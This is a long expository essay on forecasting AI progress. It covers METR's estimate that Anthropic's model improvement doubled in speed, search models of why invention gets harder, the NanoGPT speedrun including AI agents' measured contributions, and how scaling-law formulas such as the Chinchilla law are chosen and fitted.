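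| 1.5-fold | Slow in step with compute | 20.5 months | 6.5 years |

The first row is close to METR's original doubling time of about seven months, and horizons have since grown faster than that. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the extra speed to reinforcement learning, which began as a small part of companies' compute and could therefore grow much faster than the total. It could not keep doing so once it made up a sizeable fraction, so the essay predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027. This is a good example of reasoning from inputs because it explains both why the trend sped up and why the speedup would end. By autumn 2026, though, Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising faster than before, so if the reinforcement-learning boost has faded there, something else has more than replaced it.

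Compute cannot quadruple every year indefinitely, because the cost would become unaffordable. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year. Quadrupling the compute then multiplies the cost by nearly 2.9 a year, bringing it to about $190 billion after five years. Supplies of chips and electricity would have to grow at similarly steep rates, even after allowing for more efficient hardware. A limit on money, chips or electricity would flatten the trend in performance over calendar time, even if the scaling law still held.

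METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside check on how soon such limits might slow progress at one company. METR found no convincing evidence of a significant bottleneck within twelve months in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed details of that analysis from the public version. Twelve months is also a short window for extending a trend to 2030.

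### When AI speeds up its own development

Under Wright's law, a forecaster can predict production separately and then plug it into the curve. That stops working if the technology supplies its own effort, because the forecaster then has to predict the effort and the result together. As AI systems take over research, better models add research labour, which produces better models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 and had some part in over 90%.

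METR had thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to increase remarkably to cause one. To check whether progress had accelerated, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, headcount, surveys and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

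METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

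METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The first matters because the estimate is a ratio of two slopes. With invented numbers, a rise from 10 points a year to 19 is an acceleration of 1.9, but if the earlier rate was actually 13.6, the same recent progress gives only 1.4. METR's reasons that its estimate could be too high include an unusually slow period before late 2025 and the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again very recently and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects.

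The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate. Outsiders extending a calendar trend may therefore be using data that ends months before the company's own.

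METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The AI mostly worked as an assistant and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated their own speed-up at up to twelvefold. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

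Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR warned that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made checking harder, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets and keeping a "road map" from other developers. The benchmark scores give some public support for the overall acceleration, but readers mostly have to trust METR on the 80%.

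### Research compute and the 80%

The economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes that share. Ruling out training compute leaves research compute, which laboratories use to test ideas before they commit to a large run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of research labour. With research compute fixed, progress speeds up by 2^0.55, or 1.46 times. But researchers who produce twice as many ideas need twice as much compute to test them, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to provide it. Doubling the compute multiplies the pace by another 2^0.45, or 1.37, so the two together double it. Labour is then credited with 55% of the speedup and compute with 45%. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives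 AI 44% of the total acceleration, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

The argument is good, but the growth in research compute is inferred from an incentive, not measured. If extra chips were scarce, or Anthropic needed them to serve customers, research compute would have grown less and AI would account for more of the acceleration. METR and Tadepalli could also both be right in a sense. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI set off the whole acceleration, even though the extra compute directly produced nearly half of it.

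A forecast still depends on whether research compute grows with labour. If compute stays fixed, doubling the pace takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5 times the labour. A fourfold pace takes about 12 times the labour and an eightfold pace about 44 times. If compute grows in step with labour, each doubling takes only twice the labour, but the speed-up then depends on the supply of chips. Tadepalli concludes that rules restricting research compute would slow AI more than one would expect from METR's 80% figure.

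In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt's best guess is that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. The formula gives nearly the same answer. Four times the labour speeds up algorithms by 4^0.55, or 2.1 times, and if algorithms make up 60% to 80% of progress while everything else continues as before, the total is between 1.7 and 1.9. But Greenblatt thought a fourfold speed-up very unlikely at the time and guessed 1.55. METR's finding of a doubling a few months later therefore surprised people who had reasoned carefully from inputs, including, by Mowshowitz's account, METR's own team.

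Earlier forecasters also considered fast acceleration unlikely. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8%. METR's result covers one company and uses a different measure, so it does not settle that question, but METR would already not be surprised by a threefold rate.

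Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the new trend in Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. The share of work automated cannot exceed 100%, so this curve has to flatten, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. The share also does not translate directly into speed, as the exponents above show.

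*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that experts disagree on whether automating AI research will make progress accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how research works. One major assumption concerns how quickly improvements get harder to find. Laboratories were adding people and compute long before AI did much of their research, and some of that growth was needed to keep progress steady as research productivity fell. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI adds research effort faster than productivity falls.

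## Why improvement gets harder

People who expect a performance curve to flatten often argue that engineers make the easy improvements first and then run out of them. This is plausible, but it leaves open how quickly the curve should bend and whether progress should ever stop. Some economists and physicists have made the argument precise by modeling invention as a search through possible designs. In the simplest model, improvements keep getting rarer but never run out, so whether the curve bends over time depends on how fast the number of attempts grows.

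### Invention as random search

Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explains falling manufacturing costs as the result of random search within a fixed population of technological possibilities. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, start with the simplest case, a technology with only one part. Each attempt to improve it draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Engineers keep the new design only if it is cheaper than the current one.

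After n draws, they are left with the lowest. The chance that all n draws came out above some value x is (1 − x)^n, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives

average lowest cost = 1/(n + 1)

For large n, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost, so this is a power law with an exponent of 1.

Successes are much rarer than attempts. The nth draw has a 1/n chance of being the lowest so far, because each of the n draws is equally likely to be the lowest. The expected number of record lows in n draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58.

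| Attempts | Average lowest cost | Expected records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 14.4 |

A successful draw halves the cost on average, however low the cost already is, because it can land anywhere between 0 and the current cost c. But only a fraction c of all draws succeed. At a cost of 0.5, engineers need two attempts on average to find an improvement, and at 0.005 they need 200. Each improvement therefore tends to take more attempts than the last, but there is no point at which improvement suddenly stops.

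But Muth expected cost reduction to end eventually, because the set of possibilities is fixed. If there were only 1,000 possible designs, progress would end once someone found the best one, but the curve would look much like the one above until close to that point. If materials set a minimum cost, the power law would apply to the part of the cost above that minimum.

Sahal's argument applies to attempts as well as to units produced. If cumulative attempts grow exponentially, the cost falls over time in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If engineers instead make the same number of attempts every year, the cost halves between years 1 and 2, again by year 4 and again by year 8, so the curve flattens.

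### How a design's complexity changes the exponent

Real experience curves usually have exponents well below 1. McNerney and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between parts. In their full model, each attempt draws new costs for one part and the d − 1 other parts it affects. Engineers accept the whole set of changes only if the combined cost falls.

This makes success rarer. The chance that d random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than some small total C is C^d/d!, so halving the combined cost makes the next success 2^d times as rare. Good designs may also be scarcer for some kinds of part than for others. McNerney and colleagues describe this with a number γ, where the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ. Putting the two together gives

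exponent = 1/(γd)

| γd | Exponent | Cost after doubling the attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 0.5 | 71% | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 79% | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.1 | 93% | 1,024 times |

With γd = 3, costs fall by about 20% per doubling, which is typical of experience curves. The total number of parts does not affect the exponent, but a design with more parts improves slowly for longer before the power law sets in. A forecaster who fitted a power law to that early period would underestimate the later rate of improvement.

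In most designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. The parts that improve most slowly come to make up most of the cost, and they set the long-run exponent. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven parts and found that the number of these bottlenecks also affects how smooth the curve is. When several parts were equally slow to improve, the cost fell fairly steadily. When one part was much slower, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. Attempts to improve that part rarely succeeded, but they removed much of the remaining cost when they did. So a single bottleneck can cause a long flat stretch even when plenty of improvements remain.

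McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers in this model learn nothing from earlier attempts and never rearrange the design to make its parts less dependent on each other. A more serious weakness is that γ is hard to measure independently. Anyone who knows a technology's exponent and d can always choose a γ that fits, so the match with typical experience curves is only weak evidence for the model. McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing many technologies to see whether those with more interdependent parts improve more slowly.

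### Rising effort behind a straight line

The best-known evidence that improvement gets harder comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They found that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. With productivity at this lower level, the original number of researchers would have needed about 36 years for each doubling.

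The easy improvements in chip design were already running out in 1980, but that alone was not a good reason to predict a slowdown in Moore's law. The trend continued because the industry kept adding researchers, by roughly 7% a year over four decades. More effort does not always make up for falling productivity. In drug discovery, spending also rose steeply, but the output of new drugs did not keep pace.

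Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) describes a similar pattern across US manufacturing. For three decades, until the mid-1980s, a rapidly growing number of researchers produced a roughly constant number of patents a year, and productivity growth did not rise with research employment. Kortum explains this with a model in which researchers sample from distributions of potential inventions. The intuition comes from the one-part model above, where a constant number of successes a year reduces costs by a constant percentage but takes an exponentially growing number of attempts. Patents are a crude measure of success, however, since later ones may cover more valuable inventions.

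New science can make the search easier again. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treat applied research as a search in a given distribution and basic research as shifting that distribution. If engineers have reached a cost of 0.01, for example, one attempt in 100 succeeds. If a discovery then lets them draw costs from between 0 and 0.1, one attempt in ten will succeed. In their model, the productivity of applied research depends on the gap between current practice and basic knowledge. If both kinds of research stay constant, technology eventually improves as fast as basic knowledge does. A trend can therefore stay straight without growing effort, as long as basic knowledge keeps advancing.

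### The NanoGPT speedrun

Historical studies of research productivity have to rely on rough counts of researchers and patents. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in AI training, is a much smaller case, but every successful step is on record. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets the task of training a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The first run, from Andrej Karpathy's llm.c project in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By April 2026, contributors had set 82 records, counting that first run, and cut the time to about 80 seconds.

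METR (2026) estimated how much labour this took. The history divides at record 19, set in January 2025 (the average cuts are worked out from the published times):

| | Up to record 19 | Records 20 to 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 45 to 3.1 minutes | 3.1 to about 1.4 minutes |
| Average cut per record | 14% | 1.3% |
| Labour per 1% speedup | about $200 | about $2,500 |

Later steps were about a tenth as large as early ones. Each 1% improvement then cost $2,400 (16 hours of work at $150 an hour), about twelve times as much as before.

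Much of this change came from where the ideas originated. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by origin. The first 20 mostly imported or adapted known techniques. Only one was an invention, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) called Muon, which companies later used for much larger models. A third of the later records were inventions. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast overall, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software library. Other people had already paid for the research behind such steps, so the $200 figure leaves out most of the real cost. As in Evenson and Kislev's model, progress was cheap while researchers already knew many techniques that the speedrun had not yet used.

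After record 19, however, METR found no further increase in the labour needed for a 1% speedup, which was about the same at 1.5 minutes as at 3 minutes. In the one-part search model, halving the cost doubles the effort needed for each further 1% improvement, and with γd = 3 the effort rises eightfold. METR found the stability somewhat surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

The two prolific contributors METR interviewed suggested one explanation, which is that the remaining ideas were becoming scarcer while their own tools and intuition were improving, and the two effects roughly cancelled. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One record that cut the time by 0.7% took about 25 hours, including about 20 hours of mostly unsuccessful exploration.

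The labour estimates are also too rough to rule out a rise in the labour needed for each 1% speedup. METR had contributors' own figures for only six records, which took 142 hours and gave a combined speedup of 9.8%. For the rest, it had an AI model estimate the effort from the code and discussions. On the six records with both figures, the model's estimates matched the contributors' only weakly and were 37% too low in total. METR corrected for this by scaling up all the estimates by the same factor, which cannot reveal a trend that the model missed. If later records took more failed attempts than the finished code suggests, the labour needed for each 1% could have risen without appearing in the estimates. METR's total of 1,650 hours for all contributors also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas.

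Progress was less even in calendar time. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. One reader commented on that post that they had thought the speedrun was saturated after a 15-fold improvement. If the effort needed for a 1% speedup really was stable, people probably put in less effort during the pause.

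METR used the speedrun to compare AI agents with people. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. Starting from record 78, METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 for computing and model use. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which correspond to horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people need $1,000 for each 1% speedup, the two best models' horizons fall to $120 and $160. If they need $10,000, the horizons rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

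METR explains the agents' diminishing returns by comparing them to apple picking. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly, and running it again doesn't help it reach higher. The agents mostly adjusted numerical settings, although the speedrun's maintainer liked a few of their ideas, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate contest that counts training steps instead of time. Two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

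The speedrun's steady period ended in the autumn of 2026. Small steps had brought the time down to 67.6 seconds before a large bundle of changes cut it by 41%, to 39.9 seconds. On 28 October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a further cut of 83%, to 6.7 seconds, which was a larger improvement than all the others since January 2025 combined. At METR's rate of 16 hours per 1%, that cut would have taken roughly 2,900 hours, far more than METR's total for everyone up to April.

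Earlier contributors had mostly left the machine's CPUs idle while the H100s trained the model. Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, showing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. In the search models' terms, this looks more like a shift to a new distribution than another lucky draw from the old one. The gain may not carry over to larger models, which train on so much more text that most common phrases appear in it many times. But a forecaster who extended the steady trend would have missed the gain, and so would one who expected the small steps to keep shrinking.

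### Why scaling laws follow power laws

Search models describe researchers looking for better designs. Scaling laws need a different explanation, because they hold even when researchers keep the method the same and only enlarge the model, dataset or training run. Two leading explanations trace the power law to the structure of the data.

One explanation is that some skills are useful far more often than others. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, credit Michaud and colleagues, among others, with the idea that a model learns many separate skills whose importance follows a power law. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^-(1+a), and a model learns skills in that order. Once it has learned n of them, its excess loss comes from the rarer skills, whose frequencies add up to an amount roughly proportional to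 n^-a. The model learns each skill all at once, but there are so many skills that the total loss falls smoothly. Later skills reduce the loss less because the model needs them less often, not necessarily because they are harder to learn or less valuable to someone who needs them.

If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, the exponent for parameters is a. If each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, D tokens are enough to learn a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+a)), so the exponent for data is a/(1+a). Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, which implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. This counts against the simple version of the theory, though not decisively, because they fitted their curves without a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues find that this can make an exponent look less than half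 its true size.

On this account, the power law ends when the model runs out of skills to learn. With a fixed body of text, that happens once the remaining skills are too rare for the model to pick up, and more text would extend the law. If the world contained only a limited number of skills, the loss would follow the power law until the model had learned the last one, then stop falling with little warning. Brunborg's result fits the idea that rare material limits a small model. On passages that appeared only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, including some from *Moby-Dick*, the loss was 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them, although most of the overall gain came from more ordinary phrases.

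The other explanation, which Bahri and colleagues helped develop, concerns the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways examples can vary. If a model divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each, halving the width of the regions takes twice as many regions in one dimension and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. With N parameters, the width therefore shrinks only as N^(-1/d). If the model fits a straight line or flat surface within each region, the error grows with the square of the width and the squared error with the fourth power of the width, so the loss falls as N^(-4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would then imply about 53 dimensions.

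If this explanation is right, the data largely determines the exponent. A better method could lower the whole curve, but changing its slope would take different data or a way to ignore some of the variation. The law would hold until the regions were as small as the smallest predictable detail in the data, after which the curve would stay flat at its floor. The law would stop holding earlier for a model trained on too few examples, because the gaps between examples would limit its accuracy however many parameters it had.

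Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain power laws for the loss to follow one. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, took random walks along the links, and trained small language models to predict the next point. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted these results better than exponentials did, with about 7 times less squared error for parameters and 24 times less for data. Part of the reason may be sampling error. If predictions were based only on counts of how often each point followed another, the excess loss would fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

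They also trained models on simpler and simpler imitations of English. As the text got simpler, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, while the one for data stayed near 0.5. Real language contains power laws, such as the one relating a word's frequency to its rank, and these may well help set the exponents. But since a scaling law can arise without them, a forecaster could not reliably predict where the law ends, even with a complete count of the rare skills left to learn.

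## Choosing a formula and fitting it

The theories that explain why loss follows a power law do not give the exponent or the loss floor in advance, so researchers have to choose a formula and fit it to small training runs to estimate both. Several formulas can fit the same small runs closely and still give very different predictions for a run thousands of times larger.

### With and without a floor

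The simplest choice is the pure power law that Kaplan and colleagues used, L = A·C^(-a), where L is the loss and C the compute. Extending it assumes that the loss can keep falling towards zero. Adding a floor E gives

L = E + A·C^(-a)

With this formula, the loss flattens out as it approaches E. Suppose researchers have runs between C = 1 and C = 100 and are considering three formulas:

| C | 3·C^(-0.0625) | 1.8 + 1.2·C^(-0.212) | 2 + C^(-0.3) |
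|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 1.86 | 2.02 |

The pure power law and the formula with a floor of 2 agree exactly at C = 1 and almost exactly at C = 100. They differ by 4% at C = 10, so a well-measured run there would distinguish them. At C = 1,000,000, the power law predicts 1.27 and the formula with a floor of 2 predicts 2.02. A formula with a floor of 1.8 is harder to rule out, because it stays within 1.5% of the one with a floor of 2 over the whole measured range.

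The disagreement looks larger when measured in compute. From left to right, the three formulas predict that reaching a loss of 2.05 takes about 440, 1,600 and 22,000 units. The curves are so flat by then that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

Leaving out the floor also lowers the fitted exponent. The pure power law fits the same points with an exponent of 0.0625, compared with 0.3 for the last formula. Barkeshli and colleagues found this bias in real runs.

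### Model size and data as separate inputs

A laboratory can spend compute on a larger model or on more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised a formula with a term for each:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term after the floor is the loss from having too small a model, and the second is the loss from having too little data. Researchers call this formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that DeepMind trained using the results.

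Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so with a fixed budget, a model 1% larger has to make do with 1% less data. The larger model lowers the first term by a%, and the missing data raises the second by b%. At the best split these changes cancel, so a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. It follows that

best model size ∝ C^(b/(a+b))

excess loss ∝ C^(-ab/(a+b))

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. With these values, the excess loss falls as compute^(-0.15), so halving it takes about 90 times the compute, rather than the millionfold increase that an exponent of 0.05 would require.

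Adding the terms assumes that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on a published set of 404 training runs called Farseer. Enlarging the model and the dataset together mostly lowered the loss by more than the two separate effects added up to. The Chinchilla law was therefore accurate for balanced runs but off by several percent for small models with a lot of data or large models with little. Videau and colleagues add one exponent to correct this:

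L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. For any other value of k, the benefit of data depends on model size, as in Kaplan and colleagues' two-input formula.

The Chinchilla law also goes wrong at the extremes. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that its predicted loss rises to infinity as the data shrinks to nothing. In reality a model that has learned nothing can simply guess evenly among all tokens, which gives a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, with a vocabulary of 32,000. Under the Chinchilla law, a larger model is also always better, although large models with few examples can overfit, which means that they memorise the examples and do worse on new ones. And the law does not distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones. Bryant and Liu propose

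L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = p/N^α + q/T^β + r·N^γ/D^δ

where L₀ is the loss from guessing, D counts only distinct examples, and T counts every example the model sees, including repeats. When h is small, L is close to E + (L₀ − E)·h, which behaves much like the Chinchilla law if data is plentiful. When data is scarce, the last term grows with N, so past some model size the best achievable loss gets worse. Someone planning to train a very large model on a limited supply of text would get opposite advice from the two formulas.

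### Formulas that allow bends

A broken power law follows one exponent up to some point and a different one after it. With one break, it can be written as

y = A·x^(-c)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-g·f)

The exponent is c well below d and c + g well above d, and f sets how gradually it changes. Extending the curve beyond the data assumes that the last fitted exponent will continue to hold.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several inputs at once, including model size, dataset size, training steps and settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). The formula has bends, and where a bend falls along one input can depend on the other inputs. The formula can also turn upwards, because too high a learning rate or too many passes over the same data makes a model worse.

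With enough bends, such a formula can approximate any smooth curve. To find out what helps it extrapolate, Caballero and colleagues compared it with three simplified versions that are just as flexible. Of 23 image-classification tasks, the full formula extrapolated best on 14, and the best simplified version did so on 5. The advantage came from restrictions on how the pieces combine, such as requiring the loss to approach a separate limit for each input in short supply.

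The formula cannot find a distant bend. Caballero and colleagues simulated data without any noise and found that the runs used for the fit still had to lie close enough to a break to predict what came after it. The one-break formula above shows why. With g = 0.2 and f = 0.5, the coming break changes y by this much:

| Distance from the break | Change in y |
|---|---|
| One hundredth of the way, x = d/100 | 0.001% |
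| One tenth of the way, x = d/10 | 0.1% |
| At the break, x = d | 7% |
| Ten times past it, x = 10d | 37% |

A forecaster whose largest run is at one hundredth of the scale where the curve breaks would have to measure loss to within a thousandth of a percent to detect any sign of the break.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, let the exponent change steadily instead. They trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action, and fitted

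L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

They report that it predicted errors well beyond the compute range of the fit. But the logarithm of the excess is a parabola in ln C, so the excess eventually falls ever faster if γ is positive and rises if γ is negative. Neither is plausible far beyond the data, so this formula is best for modest extrapolations.

### How researchers fit the constants

Most studies follow a procedure from Hoffmann and colleagues, which *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes in detail. For each run, the researcher subtracts the logarithm of the measured loss from the logarithm of the predicted loss. The difference is approximately the percentage error, so a 1% miss counts the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2.

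The next step converts each difference z into a penalty with the Huber loss:

penalty = z²/2 if |z| is at most 0.001, and otherwise 0.001·(|z| − 0.0005)

For larger misses, the penalty therefore grows in proportion to the size of the miss. A 10% miss gets about ten times the penalty of a 1% miss, whereas squaring would give it a hundred times the penalty. This keeps one failed run from pulling the whole curve towards it.

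A computer then searches for the constants with the lowest average penalty. It starts from trial values and adjusts them until small changes no longer lower the penalty, so it may stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used a grid of 4,500 starting points, combining five values for the floor, six for each of A and B, and five for each exponent. The researcher keeps the best result.

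This can still miss the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a slower program that divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest penalty that any point in a box could have, and discards boxes that cannot beat the best fit found so far. It can guarantee how close a fit is to the best possible one. They compared it with the standard method, run from 3,125 starting points, on four published sets of runs. The standard method's fits had penalties 2% to 180% above the minimum. On Meta's Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points happened to give a better fit than 3,125 did.

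In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found a related problem in the Chinchilla study when they recovered its data from the published graphs and repeated the fit. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported fitted the recovered runs poorly, and their confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the formula to many random resamples of the runs and measuring how much the constants vary. But the optimiser had stopped too early, so the refits stayed close to their starting values and gave similar constants, which made the constants look far more certain than they were.

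The original exponents also did not quite match the study's main advice, which was to increase model size and data at the same rate. Using 0.34 and 0.28 in the formula for the best split gives a model size that grows as compute^0.45, so data should grow somewhat faster. The advice has held up better than the constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2025 analysis by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in which the recommended ratio of data to parameters stayed much the same despite such discrepancies. The discrepancies therefore mattered less for dividing a budget than for forecasting loss.

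### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The Chinchilla study had itself overturned earlier advice. Zhao and Ren (2026) report in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* that the best model size grows as compute^0.73 according to Kaplan and colleagues and as compute^0.50 according to Hoffmann and colleagues. With a thousand times the compute, the best model under the first rule is about 155 times as large and is trained on 6.5 times the data. Under the second rule, model size and data each grow about 32 times. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the first rule led to early language models being under-trained, with too little data for their size.

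In 2024, Porian and colleagues traced the gap to choices that mostly affect small models. One was whether to count the parameters in the embedding, a table that converts tokens into numbers. In an invented example, a small model has 25 million parameters in the embedding and 25 million elsewhere, while a large one has 100 million in the embedding and 10 billion elsewhere. The large model is 202 times the size of the small one if embeddings are counted, and 400 times if they are not. Leaving them out therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute.

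The other choices concerned training. Researchers usually begin a run with a warm-up, in which they gradually raise the learning rate from a low value. A warm-up of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one. Researchers also need to adjust settings such as the learning rate for each model size.

Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the disagreement in models only two layers deep, just by including or excluding the embedding parameters. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. These results are compatible because a law can predict loss well under any consistent count, but its exponent for model size applies only to the count used to fit it. A laboratory that uses the exponent with a different count will build a model of the wrong size.

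Zhao and Ren argue that part of the change in exponent can be real. If the loss is a sum of several power laws with different exponents, the best split shifts as some terms shrink faster than others. In Hoffmann and colleagues' data, the small pilot runs gave an exponent of 0.67, which two correction methods reduced to 0.56 and 0.53. Extrapolating directly from the pilot runs would have repeated much of Kaplan and colleagues' mistake, even with the newer data.

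### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even a perfect optimiser would leave some uncertainty, because very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. A curve with a higher floor and a larger exponent resembles one with a lower floor and a smaller exponent, as in the table of three formulas.

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far apart such fits can be. For each of the four sets of runs, they searched for other constants with a penalty no higher than that of the standard Chinchilla fit. They then compared the most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts at 300 times the largest compute in the data, with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. If excess loss falls as compute^(-0.15), those factors correspond to differences of roughly a third to a half in excess loss.

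Some of that range comes from poor optimisation. Where the standard fit was far from the best possible fit, many mediocre alternatives counted as equally good, and a better optimum would have excluded them. But the search for extreme forecasts could also have missed some, so the true range for that penalty could be even wider.

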